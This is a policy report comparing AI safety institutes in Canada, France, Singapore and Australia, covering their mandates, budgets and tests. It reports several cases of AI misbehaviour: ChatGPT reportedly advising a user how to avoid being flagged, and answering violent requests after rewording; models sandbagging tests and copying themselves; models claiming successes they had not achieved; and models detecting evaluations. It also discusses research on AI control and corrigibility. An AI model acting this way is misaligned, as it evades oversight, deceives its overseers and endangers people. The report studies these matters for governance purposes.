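When the institute opened, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate AI, had stalled in a parliamentary committee. It died in January 2025, and AI Governance Lead (2026), a newsletter writer, notes that the government did not reintroduce it. The institute had no AI law to support and no tasks set out in law.

Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. At a Senate hearing on 14 April 2026, Senator Batters complained that Prime Minister Mark Carney had given Solomon only the general letter that every minister received (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The letter mentioned AI twice, once in connection with making government more productive by "deploying AI at scale". Solomon replied that renewing the national AI strategy early was part of the mandate. The letter left him a lot of freedom to decide what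 the institute was for.

Solomon's case for safety resembles Champagne's, so it is not a sign of drift. He told the senators that "adoption moves at the speed of trust" and that only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI.

The emphasis changed during 2026. On 5 February, Solomon presented the coming strategy to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics as "build, empower and protect", with the institute under "protect" (*Evidence*, 2026). He also called sovereignty "a form of safety", which would allow the government to count spending on Canadian data centres as protection. By April "protect" came first, and Solomon said the government had created the institute partly "to put real guardrails in place". This was a more ambitious description than the one at the launch, since an institute without powers can only advise on guardrails.

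Solomon has mostly preferred laws on particular harms to a general AI law. The government has proposed making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, and Solomon has introduced legislation that would let people have deepfakes of themselves taken down. When asked in April whether companies would keep setting their own standards, he said Canada would "not rely simply on self-regulation".

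### Three descriptions of the mission

| | Launch, November 2024 | Briefing note, September 2025 | Web page, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test models and study AI's risks | Improve scientific understanding of the most advanced systems, and provide tools to address their risks | Advance the science of AI safety so that governments can act on the risks |
| Risks | Not yet decided; CIFAR considered bias and disinformation urgent | Misinformation, deepfakes, bias and autonomous agents, among others | Impersonation, fraud, and systems that may be dangerous or "hinder human oversight" |
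| Reason for the work | Trust, adoption and productivity | Trust, adoption and innovation | Safe use, trust, adoption and innovation |

The words about human oversight, which describe something close to loss of control, come from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's web page. No minister has removed them, but the page still used the Network's old name in July 2026, so they may remain only because officials have not revised the text.

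The institute's research is better evidence. It funds work on alignment and studies autonomous agents, which it would be unlikely to do if it had lost interest in loss of control. In November 2026 Solomon also called the "alignment problem" a real concern, describing it as a system that "goes rogue and does something else" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

### The review of OpenAI

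On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told Solomon in a letter that it had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. Some of OpenAI's safety staff reportedly wanted to alert the police, but the company decided not to. The shooter then used a second account.

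Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. After the meeting on 24 February, the minister said he was disappointed that the company had offered "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later OpenAI said it would have alerted the police under its new rules, The Logic reported.

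In March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* lists what Altman agreed to:

- a direct contact with the national police
- local support services for users in distress
- a review of older cases under the new rules

The government also said Solomon would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and give the minister technical advice. By 10 April, two months after the shooting, the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026). Four days later, Solomon told the Senate that the institute was acting on his instructions and that its findings would help the government choose the right kind of regulation.

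The "protocols" were probably OpenAI's procedures for detecting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. Neither Solomon nor the company said whether the institute could also test the model, for example with some of its safeguards switched off.

The difference became important in September, when the American magazine Mother Jones described what was in the shooter's accounts. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had explained why OpenAI's system flagged the first account and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. The chatbot sometimes refused violent requests, but it answered some of them after small changes in wording. Inspectors would be much more likely to discover this by red-teaming the model than by reading the rules on when to call the police.

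OpenAI has not told the magazine's reporter whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The institute was in a much better position to ask, but the government does not appear to have published the institute's report, so Canadians cannot tell whether the institute noticed the weakness in ChatGPT or whether its advice shaped any of Solomon's legislation.

### Close to regulation, without the powers

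The review resembled a regulator's investigation in that the institute examined one company after a specific failure and reported to a minister who was deciding whether to impose rules. The work went well beyond the general research on risks that makes up most of the institute's programme.

But OpenAI gave access because of political pressure. Solomon had warned the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down", and several ministers could have caused problems for it. Such pressure is strongest after a nationally known tragedy, and would be much weaker if the institute wanted to check an unreleased model for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The EU's AI Office can legally demand documents in either case, at least from developers that the AI Act covers.

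The review may also have set a precedent. According to Jäger, Solomon said in November that the institute's work includes "model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting". The last two are closer to supervision than to research, and in 2024 officials had not decided whether to assess models before release. But at the same event, Solomon said Canada was setting up a separate digital regulator that would "have teeth". The government seems to want the institute to supply the technical evidence and the regulator to handle enforcement.

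That division of labour would be sensible because the institute could keep working with companies like Cohere as a research partner, which would be harder if it also fined them. The arrangement would still be incomplete if the new regulator could not make companies open their models to the institute's testers.

### What the national strategy added

Carney launched a new AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The government promised C$50 million to expand the institute, and Solomon later called this "another" C$50 million, so it appears to be on top of the original amount. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists tracking new risks, technical research, and "transparent evaluations of AI models" as uses for the money. The promise includes no statute or staffing target.

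The government did not say how many years the new money covers. If it also covers five years and overlaps with the original budget, the institute will have about C$20 million (US$14 million) a year, more than the American center receives but only a fraction of the British budget.

Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, put the strategy's total spending at C$2.3 billion, of which the institute gets about 2%. Research commercialisation gets C$130 million, and a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI gets C$50 million, the same as the institute. The total also includes AI training and some measures the government had already announced, so not all of the other 98% is spending on industry. Outside the institute, Canada and Germany have also invested C$150 million in a safety project by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to build AI that, by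 design, cannot "go rogue".

The Prime Minister's Office (2026) set more precise goals for growth than for safety. The government wants business adoption of AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034 and expects 250,000 new jobs within five years. Before the strategy came out, 160 academics, lawyers, experts and organisations criticised the public consultation for prioritising business interests and noted that the government's expert task force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups.

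Their criticism applies more to the adoption targets than to the institute, whose budget roughly doubled. As in Japan, the government probably funded safety partly because it wanted more adoption. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and the government believes that low trust and poor knowledge of AI are slowing its adoption by businesses.

In September 2026, Solomon discussed an international AI safety organisation with other G7 governments, as Karadeglija reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon and Carney have since proposed a Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing, incident reports and releases. It would be modelled on the body that coordinates financial regulators.

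### More work, with little of it public

| Indicator | At the founding | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Government decision; no powers | Same | None |
| Stated mission | Test models, study risks, build trust | Same, with model release and incident reporting | Wider |
| Range of risks | Not yet decided | Deepfakes, bias, agents, alignment | Wider |
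| Staff and money | C$50 million over five years | Another C$50 million; size of staff unclear | More money |
| Published work | None yet | Joint tests, a research agenda, a first blog post | More, but still little |
| Consequences | None yet | Review of OpenAI; the minister awaited its advice before choosing rules | Stronger, with results unknown |

The Canadian institute has kept its founding task while gaining money and responsibilities. It still works on human oversight and on the social harms that Britain dropped. The security framing is strongest in its work with Britain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) puts common security standards first among the partnership's priorities.

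The evidence is good on the institute's funding and research topics but poor on its testing. The institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose, in July 2026, 20 months after it launched. By the standard in that post, the government should publish at least a summary of the OpenAI review, leaving out private data and anything that would help people evade the safeguards.

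Solomon's interest in safety has helped the institute so far, but within months a successor could end the reviews of companies and choose different projects for the National Research Council.

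## France's evaluation body under the defence and security secretariat

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has two leaders and four member organisations, whereas a single minister can redirect Canada's institute. The French government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025 to protect national security and build public trust, two weeks before Britain put "Security" in its institute's name. Because security was part of INESIA's original purpose, its security work in 2026 does not show that its mandate changed. The mandate could still have changed if INESIA dropped other work that its founders announced.

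### Launched for the Paris summit

The AI Action Summit, which France co-chaired with India, opened in Paris ten days after the launch. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) repeats the government's announcement that France wanted to be among the world's leaders in AI. The economy ministry wanted tools to make AI secure so that the technology could develop further. It named medicine, education, industry and information as sensitive sectors that needed a framework for using AI. It also promised to contribute to the scientific study of all the technology's effects, which extend well beyond national security.

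Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, said the institute would help people "use AI in confidence", Indiplomacy reported. In *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a plan to make France an AI power, the government presented INESIA as a way to create trust, alongside public "AI cafés" around the country. The government also called the institute a first in Europe, although Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office are both older.

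The summit presented trustworthy AI partly as something to build and sell. The launches listed by info.gouv.fr include an energy comparison of more than 200 models, a ranking of AI systems by security, and a foundation for trustworthy AI. INESIA's members contributed a paper on building trust in AI by managing cyber risks. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency and one of those members, says the other three co-signed it, along with 19 international partners and the defence ministry's AI agency.

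The launch came before the US vice-president's speech at the summit, so foreign pressure doesn't explain this framing. French officials already saw AI as a defence matter. When Chappaz appeared before the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale in 2025, its chair called AI and cyber technology fundamentally "dual", meaning both civil and military. A year before INESIA opened, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, had described the British and American approach as centred on national security risks.

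### Two leaders and no staff of its own

Institut Montaigne had called for a French AI "authority", but the government chose a much lighter structure. INESIA has no legal personality, according to *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview published by the computer science institute Inria. Its researchers and engineers come from its four members: ANSSI, Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and the digital regulation experts of PEReN. They had worked together for more than a year before the launch, so INESIA mostly gave existing cooperation a name and leadership.

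INESIA is led by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which also promotes AI. The directorate helps steer Pionniers de l'IA, a programme that funds promising but uncertain AI projects, according to *Où va l'IA* (2026), the record of a hearing held by Opecst, parliament's science and technology office. The secretariat, which includes ANSSI, is a counterweight to the directorate.

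The government could change INESIA's tasks without asking parliament. But Inria and LNE have their own missions and budgets, so they would probably keep working on AI reliability even if INESIA's leaders lost interest in it.

### Four lines of work

INESIA presented its research on 7 December 2026 at a conference on AI evaluation and security. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four lines of work. Three match risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to consider.

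| INESIA's line of work | What it measures | Matching danger in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | How well models can help attack an information system | Offensive hacking |
| AI agents | Described in the same words as cybersecurity | Unclear |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks | Sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry that models share | Help with such weapons |
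| Information manipulation | How models respond to narratives in public debate | Harmful manipulation |

INESIA has no separate line of work on loss of control, the Code's fourth danger. The topic would fit best under agents, but ANSSI's description of that line repeats the cybersecurity description word for word, probably by mistake. It is therefore unclear whether INESIA studies the risk that agents will act outside their instructions, or only the risk that attackers will use them.

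Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, a senior science official at Inria, which is a member of INESIA, told the Opecst hearing in April 2026 that AI agents raise many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He also called the evaluation of models and their safety a very open subject, and said it was now INESIA's responsibility.

At the same hearing, Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, an independent French centre for AI safety, described four systemic risks. INESIA has lines of work on three of them. The fourth came from the models themselves, which in experiments had deliberately done badly on tests or copied themselves. Senator Corinne Narassiguin, who co-wrote the office's 2024 report on AI, concluded that people had somewhat set aside existential risks to focus on shorter-term ones. The senator was talking about the general debate, but the remark also applies to INESIA's list.

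In November, France signed the Paris Declaration, which names loss of control. Like Japan, it has internationally recognised a risk that its own institute does not visibly test for. Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026), apparently the French text of the declaration, also describes the adoption of reliable AI as a driver of economic progress. The government was still combining security with adoption, as it had at INESIA's launch.

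The work on information manipulation helps detect foreign influence campaigns, but it is politically sensitive because testers have to decide which narratives to include and they work for a body led from the prime minister's office. Publishing the test questions would let outsiders check whether the work targets foreign campaigns and not domestic opinion. Britain avoided some of this difficulty in 2025 by saying that its institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

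For 2027, INESIA plans to develop better evaluation methods and "sovereign" skills in adversarial testing, which would make France less dependent on foreign red-teamers. It also wants to follow the diagnosis of AI incidents. That could extend its work to loss of control, since several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents acting outside their instructions.

### First results after 22 months

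INESIA published its first work on the day of the conference, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presents the institute as part of France's effort to gain influence in AI security, because the country is far behind the United States and China in building models. This gives the government a reason to support INESIA even if its tests do little for French companies.

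The main publication is a technical report by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN on what AI can do in cybersecurity. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes the tests, which involved flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet), a forged signature, and a replica of a road tunnel. In the tunnel test, AI models took control of the fans. Real tunnels use fans to clear smoke during a fire, so this kind of attack could kill people. A test on a replica gives much better evidence of that danger than written questions about hacking.

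The models did some impressive work, but they also made mistakes and claimed successes they had not achieved. South Korea and Singapore had found similar false reports of success in their joint test of agents. ANSSI also points out that models able to analyse source code could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly.

On the same day, three of INESIA's members and the data protection authority, CNIL, jointly released a privacy tool called PANAME. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) describes it as an open-source library that attacks a model to find out whether it has memorised personal data. Models can reveal such data unexpectedly, as ChatGPT once did when asked to repeat the word "poem". CNIL is not a member of INESIA, so PANAME is only partly the institute's work, but it shows that the members still study harms to individuals as well as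 threats to the state.

### Money and people

Neither LNE's account of INESIA's launch nor ANSSI's account of the conference includes its budget or headcount. The closest figure is the €13.5 million reported in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) for an Inria research programme on evaluating AI safety and reliability. The money comes under France 2030, a national investment plan that also supports INESIA. INESIA contributes to the programme, according to Gerbeau, but the budget is not INESIA's.

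Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (2026) reports that the state plans to spend €130 million on AI for cyber defence, almost ten times the amount for the Inria programme. As in Britain, none of the larger sum has to be spent on testing AI models.

France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), reviewed the wider AI strategy and found that the state had spent only 35% of the €1.1 billion planned for 2023 to 2025 by the end of June 2025, because most programmes started slowly. The planned sum was already a third less than the state first announced. The court's chart divides the money among training and research, generative AI, embedded and low-energy AI, and adoption by companies. It has no separate category for evaluation, although the research money may cover some of it. If the Inria programme starts as slowly as most others did, testers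 could wait a long time for its €13.5 million.

The auditors also found that AI policy governance was still complex, despite some successful coordination. INESIA can be seen as part of the solution, because it brings four organisations together without creating a fifth. But it also gives them two more leaders to satisfy, and those leaders could disagree if a test result threatened a French company's sales.

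According to the Sénat, the 2026 budget gave the secretariat 18 new posts, the only ones created in its part of the prime minister's budget, while three other bodies lost a total of 25. The secretariat has many other duties, so perhaps few of the new staff will work on AI.

ANSSI may already be short of capacity. By August 2026 it was receiving so many requests to assess products containing AI that it sought an outside review of its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). ANSSI also supplies some of INESIA's engineers, and urgent requests could easily take them away from research on frontier models.

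### Brussels and the Network

According to ANSSI, INESIA's work helps implement the EU AI Act. INESIA can offer methods and evidence, but the AI Office holds the powers over developers. If French testers found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, they would need the Office to act on it. The Office's small safety unit could benefit considerably from French expertise.

French authorities also supervise many AI products under the Act, and INESIA's members could help them test those products. Such testing would be closer to the founders' interest in medicine and education than the current research on attacks and weapons is.

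France joined the Network two months before it had its own institute. The government said INESIA would let France "play a full role" in the Network. France took part in the Network's July 2025 test of agents, and INESIA plans closer technical cooperation with the other institutes in 2027.

There is less evidence that INESIA's findings have changed anything in France. President Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI in October 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*). At that time, almost two years after the EU's deadline, companies' new security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session. INESIA can recommend better protection, but many companies will have little legal reason to follow its advice until the bill passes.

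### A narrower purpose

| Indicator | At the founding | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Government decision; no legal personality or powers | Same | None |
| Stated mission | National security, reliability, public trust and support for regulation | Research presented as serving national security, with support for the AI Act | Slightly towards security |
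| Range of risks | All effects of AI, with sensitive sectors named | Hacking, agents, weapons and information manipulation | More specific, perhaps narrower |
| Staff and money | Drawn from four members | Same; €13.5 million for a related Inria programme | More money nearby |
| Published work | None yet | A cybersecurity report; a privacy tool shared with CNIL | More, but very recent |
| Consequences | None yet | Advice to the state and support for the AI Act | Little public evidence |

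In 2025 the government wanted INESIA to support the use of AI in hospitals and schools as well as to protect the state. ANSSI now says all four lines of work aim to adapt the state's response to national security risks. This description might only reflect the priorities of a cybersecurity agency writing about its own field. LNE, which has long tested the reliability of ordinary AI systems, did not co-write the December report and might have described INESIA differently.

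The change could also mean that the secretariat now has more influence over INESIA than the enterprise directorate does. If so, INESIA would be shifting its focus away from the ordinary reliability of AI systems, even though its security work is what the founders asked for. An INESIA evaluation of medical or educational AI would be good evidence against this.

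## Singapore's safety testing as a service to industry

France created INESIA partly to protect the state, whereas Singapore's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government programme, then almost two years old, to help companies prove that their AI works. The Singapore institute's mandate has changed very little since 2024, perhaps because it never required much of companies.

### Testing tools before an institute

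In May 2022 Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems. *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), presented it as a way for companies to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner". IMDA regulates communications and media and promotes the digital economy.

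The government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the same year, with S$50 million (about US$37 million) for research on "trust technologies", such as ways to analyse data without exposing personal information. The centre still lists helping industry to digitalise among its objectives. IMDA made it Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute therefore inherited the centre's budget and commercial purpose.

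Three organisations share the work:

| Organisation | What it is | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Government agency | Policy, guidance for companies, relations with other countries |
| AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | University research centre | Research and technical tests |
| AI Verify Foundation | Non-profit subsidiary of IMDA with about 200 member organisations | Open-source testing tools; bringing companies and testers together |

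Singapore's AI testing bodies are not very independent of each other. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes IMDA as the "overall government agency" responsible for it. AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI assurance work in the real world* names Lee Wan Sie as the foundation's executive director. Lee also represented IMDA on the committee behind Singapore's 2026 safety research agenda. As in South Korea, the people who oversee the tests also want the local AI industry to grow.

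### What AI assurance is

AI assurance is independent testing that a buyer or regulator can rely on. A hospital that buys a chatbot cannot easily check the seller's claims, and the seller has an interest in reporting good results. An outside firm can test the chatbot and report what it finds, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts for investors.

This only works if the testers are competent and use comparable methods. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, companies in Singapore's 2025 AI assurance trial wanted standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome", and an accreditation scheme for testing firms.

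The British institute mostly tests general models for dangerous abilities. Assurance firms usually test a finished product for a particular job, because a model reliable enough to draft emails may not be reliable enough to summarise medical records.

### The pilot, step by step

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris summit in February 2025 (MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025)). IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation recruited companies with generative AI products and helped match them with testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) reports 17 products and 16 testing firms. About half the organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. The products included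 a bank's email generator, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a tool that screens job candidates.

Each company then chose the risks that mattered most for its product. At least 15 of the 17 were concerned about inaccurate or inconsistent answers. Breaking industry rules and producing harmful content came next, with at least nine companies each, and at least five chose unfair bias.

Next, the testers had to find a way to measure each risk. For the recruitment tool, they used impact ratios, which compare the rates at which the tool selects candidates of different sexes or races. They ran the tests in March and April. In some tests they used standard questions or real records, while in others they attacked the product or simulated unusual customers. To score the answers, they most often used human reviewers and AI models acting as judges, each for 13 or 14 products.

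Finding realistic test data was a problem for 13 of the 17 products. The foundation advised companies to budget for creating their own data, to choose which risks to test for according to how people would use the product, and to check AI judges against human experts. It recommended testing the steps inside a product as well as its final answer.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 3% for 300 tests. Catching such a fault with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 92,000 tests, not the 10,000 or so that Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing company Guardrails AI gave in the pilot's report. With 10,000 tests, the chance is only about 63%. A clean result from a small test is therefore weak evidence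 that a product with millions of users has no rare faults.

### Did testing change or stop a product?

The clearest example of a change is AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a plan to test the chatbot, improve it, and test it again to see whether the improvements had worked. The French company PRISM Eval sent AskMax about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities. An AI judge scored each answer from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information.

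Guardrails AI separately simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, checking for invented facts, toxic language and refusals of reasonable questions. Testing for refusals as well was sensible, because a company could easily make a chatbot safer by having it refuse almost everything. But the published study doesn't include the scores or the improvements, and there was no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be.

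At Changi General Hospital, testers checked an AI application that summarises colonoscopy and laboratory reports and recommends when a patient should return. They used about 100 anonymised reports and compared the extracted facts and the final recommendation with experts' answers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the recommendation was sometimes right even though some of the facts behind it were wrong. A test of the final answer alone would have missed those errors, which might lead to bad advice for another patient. The testers suggested that the application show the source text for each fact so that doctors could check it.

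Nothing in the published findings indicates that the pilot stopped a product. It was unlikely to, since 16 of the 17 products were already in use, seven of them as trial versions or with a limited group of users. IMDA and the foundation "sought no access to the actual results". This probably made companies more willing to volunteer, but the government could not learn from the pilot which products had failed.

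The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists the programme's aims as reducing barriers to adopting generative AI, informing standards and helping an assurance market grow.

### The Singapore Consensus and control of advanced AI

In April 2025 Singapore also hosted more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI risks far beyond unreliable chatbots. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agreed on under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

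The part on control includes a section on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and may try to undermine the people overseeing it. The researchers wanted more work on containing such systems, using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI, and "corrigibility", meaning that a system lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down. The section addresses loss of control much more directly than anything in Japan's plans for its institute.

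Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps loss of control as a research topic and adds a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. The section on control no longer lists corrigibility separately, and its title refers to "highly capable AI systems" instead of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. But the paper now treats some of the control problem as current. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy, and developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI.

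The two documents are research agendas, and the 2025 contributors took part as individuals. The documents show what Singapore is willing to host, but not what its institute tests. The institute has recently worked with other countries on safety tests in several languages, and with South Korea on leaks of sensitive data by AI agents. It also studies emotional dependency on AI. It says it examines the behaviour that emerges as agents become more autonomous, but its published examples do not include tests of whether an agent resists shutdown or escapes control.

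### Guidance on agents

In January 2026 IMDA published voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises its four parts:

- assess and limit the risks in advance
- make people meaningfully accountable
- use technical controls
- help users to act responsibly

An organisation can ignore the guidance without penalty but remains legally accountable for what its AI agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

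The 2026 Consensus came with a more detailed companion report on agents. The companion report's ten principles include giving an agent as few permissions as possible, keeping records that allow audits, and being able to interrupt the agent. Some of the material on corrigibility that the main report dropped therefore reappears as practical advice to companies.

In October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The government also announced the accreditation scheme that companies in the pilot had asked for, and a taskforce on cyber threats that use AI (Telecompaper, *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*). Accreditation could make assurance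 more reliable, especially if hospitals or ministries bought only products tested by accredited firms.

### Comparing the texts of 2024 and 2026

The table compares the Digital Trust Centre's undated description of the institute with the institute's current page. The description appears to come from the institute's first months because it lists "initial areas of interest".

| | Early description | Current page |
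|---|---|---|
| Aim | Address gaps in the global science of AI safety | Same |
| Main areas | Testing; safe design and use of models; content assurance; governance and policy | Technical testing; effects on society; international partnerships |
| Whom it helps | Government, with scientific advice on AI policy | Organisations, policymakers and researchers |
| Loss of control | Not among the areas | Not named |

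The wording of the aim has barely changed. The main areas no longer include safe model design, which suggests that the institute now concentrates on testing systems that others have built. Companies are also more prominent, and the current page mentions "optimising the benefits of AI". By contrast, when Singapore and Britain agreed to work together in 2024, GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* said in a heading that the focus would be safety "rather than use".

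The AI Verify Foundation went further in its pilot report, calling for a shift from the safety of models to the reliability of the products built on them, though it described work on model safety as "necessary, but not sufficient". This continues what AI Verify was already doing in 2022, whereas a similar call in Britain or the United States would look like evidence that the mandate had drifted. IMDA has also moved toward model safety, agreeing with Microsoft in June 2026 to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

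### Why the mandate has been stable

The best explanation is that Singapore presented safety as good for business from the start. A minister who wants more companies to adopt AI has no reason to rename or redirect an institute that already exists partly to encourage adoption. Testing is also becoming an industry that the government wants to attract. Under its refreshed AI strategy, the government aims to make Singapore a global hub for testing industrial AI and agents, according to *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026).

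Political continuity may help too. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming government has wanted to distance itself from a predecessor's institute, as the Trump administration did in 2025. South Korea's case weakens this explanation, because its institute kept its name and tasks after the presidency changed parties in 2025.

Singapore also has no general AI law, so companies had no statutory deadlines to try to postpone, as they could in the EU. Parliament does act on narrow problems, and the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* notes that it can pass laws on subjects such as election deepfakes within weeks. The think tank also lists model-level risks as a weakness in Singapore's approach.

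A less flattering explanation, compatible with the other three, is that the mandate is stable because it requires so little of companies. They volunteer, choose which risks to test and keep the results. Most would want to fix inaccurate answers anyway, since customers complain about them. The harder cases are products that would earn less if they were safer, such as a companion app that makes its users dependent on it. The institute studies emotional dependency, but it cannot make a company act on its findings.

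The 2026 Consensus supports this objection, even though IMDA helped to organise it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods would not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Singapore has put most of its effort into methods. The pilot has some value for safety, because it tested for bias and harmful content and appears to have improved at least one widely used chatbot, but it has not yet shown what happens when a company disagrees with a tester.

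| Indicator | At the founding | Late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Same | None |
| Legal mandate | Government designation; no powers | Same | None |
| Stated mission | Address gaps in safety science | Same, with more help for organisations | Slightly towards industry |
| Range of risks | Testing, safe design, content | Languages, agents, effects on society | Wider for everyday harms |
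| Staff and money | S$50 million for the host centre from 2022 | Same grant listed; size of staff unclear | Unclear |
| Published work | AI Verify and other tools | Joint tests, guidance, two research agendas | More |
| Consequences | None yet | Improvements planned for one chatbot; no known stopped launch | Weak |

On 17 September 2026 Teo raised the possibility of AI safety regulation (AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026) and compared the safeguards AI needs with those in aviation (CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows*, 2026). Her argument was still about trust and confident use. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but nobody in Singapore's testing programme has a similar power over an AI model. If the government created one, the institute might have to defend a finding that cost a company money, which would make it much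 harder to keep good relations with industry.

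## Australia, India and other governments that founded institutes later

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore founded their institutes before Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" in 2025, so they may have kept their names and tasks partly out of habit. Governments that founded institutes later had a freer choice, and if safety had gone out of favour, they would likely have avoided both the word and safety work.

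Australia is the best case for this test because it announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain renamed its institute and almost six months after the United States did the same. India announced its institute on 30 January 2025, two weeks before Britain's change.

### An institute in place of a law

Australia originally planned a law on AI. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The minister at the time, Ed Husic, said Australians wanted stronger protections. But on 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the institute, the government published a National AI Plan and said it would rely on existing laws instead. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) described this as a retreat from the earlier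 plans.

The two announcements were connected. In November 2025, officials told ministers that the institute was "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", but in February 2026 they wrote that it was not an enforcement body and had no statutory powers. Both statements appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal briefings released under freedom of information law.

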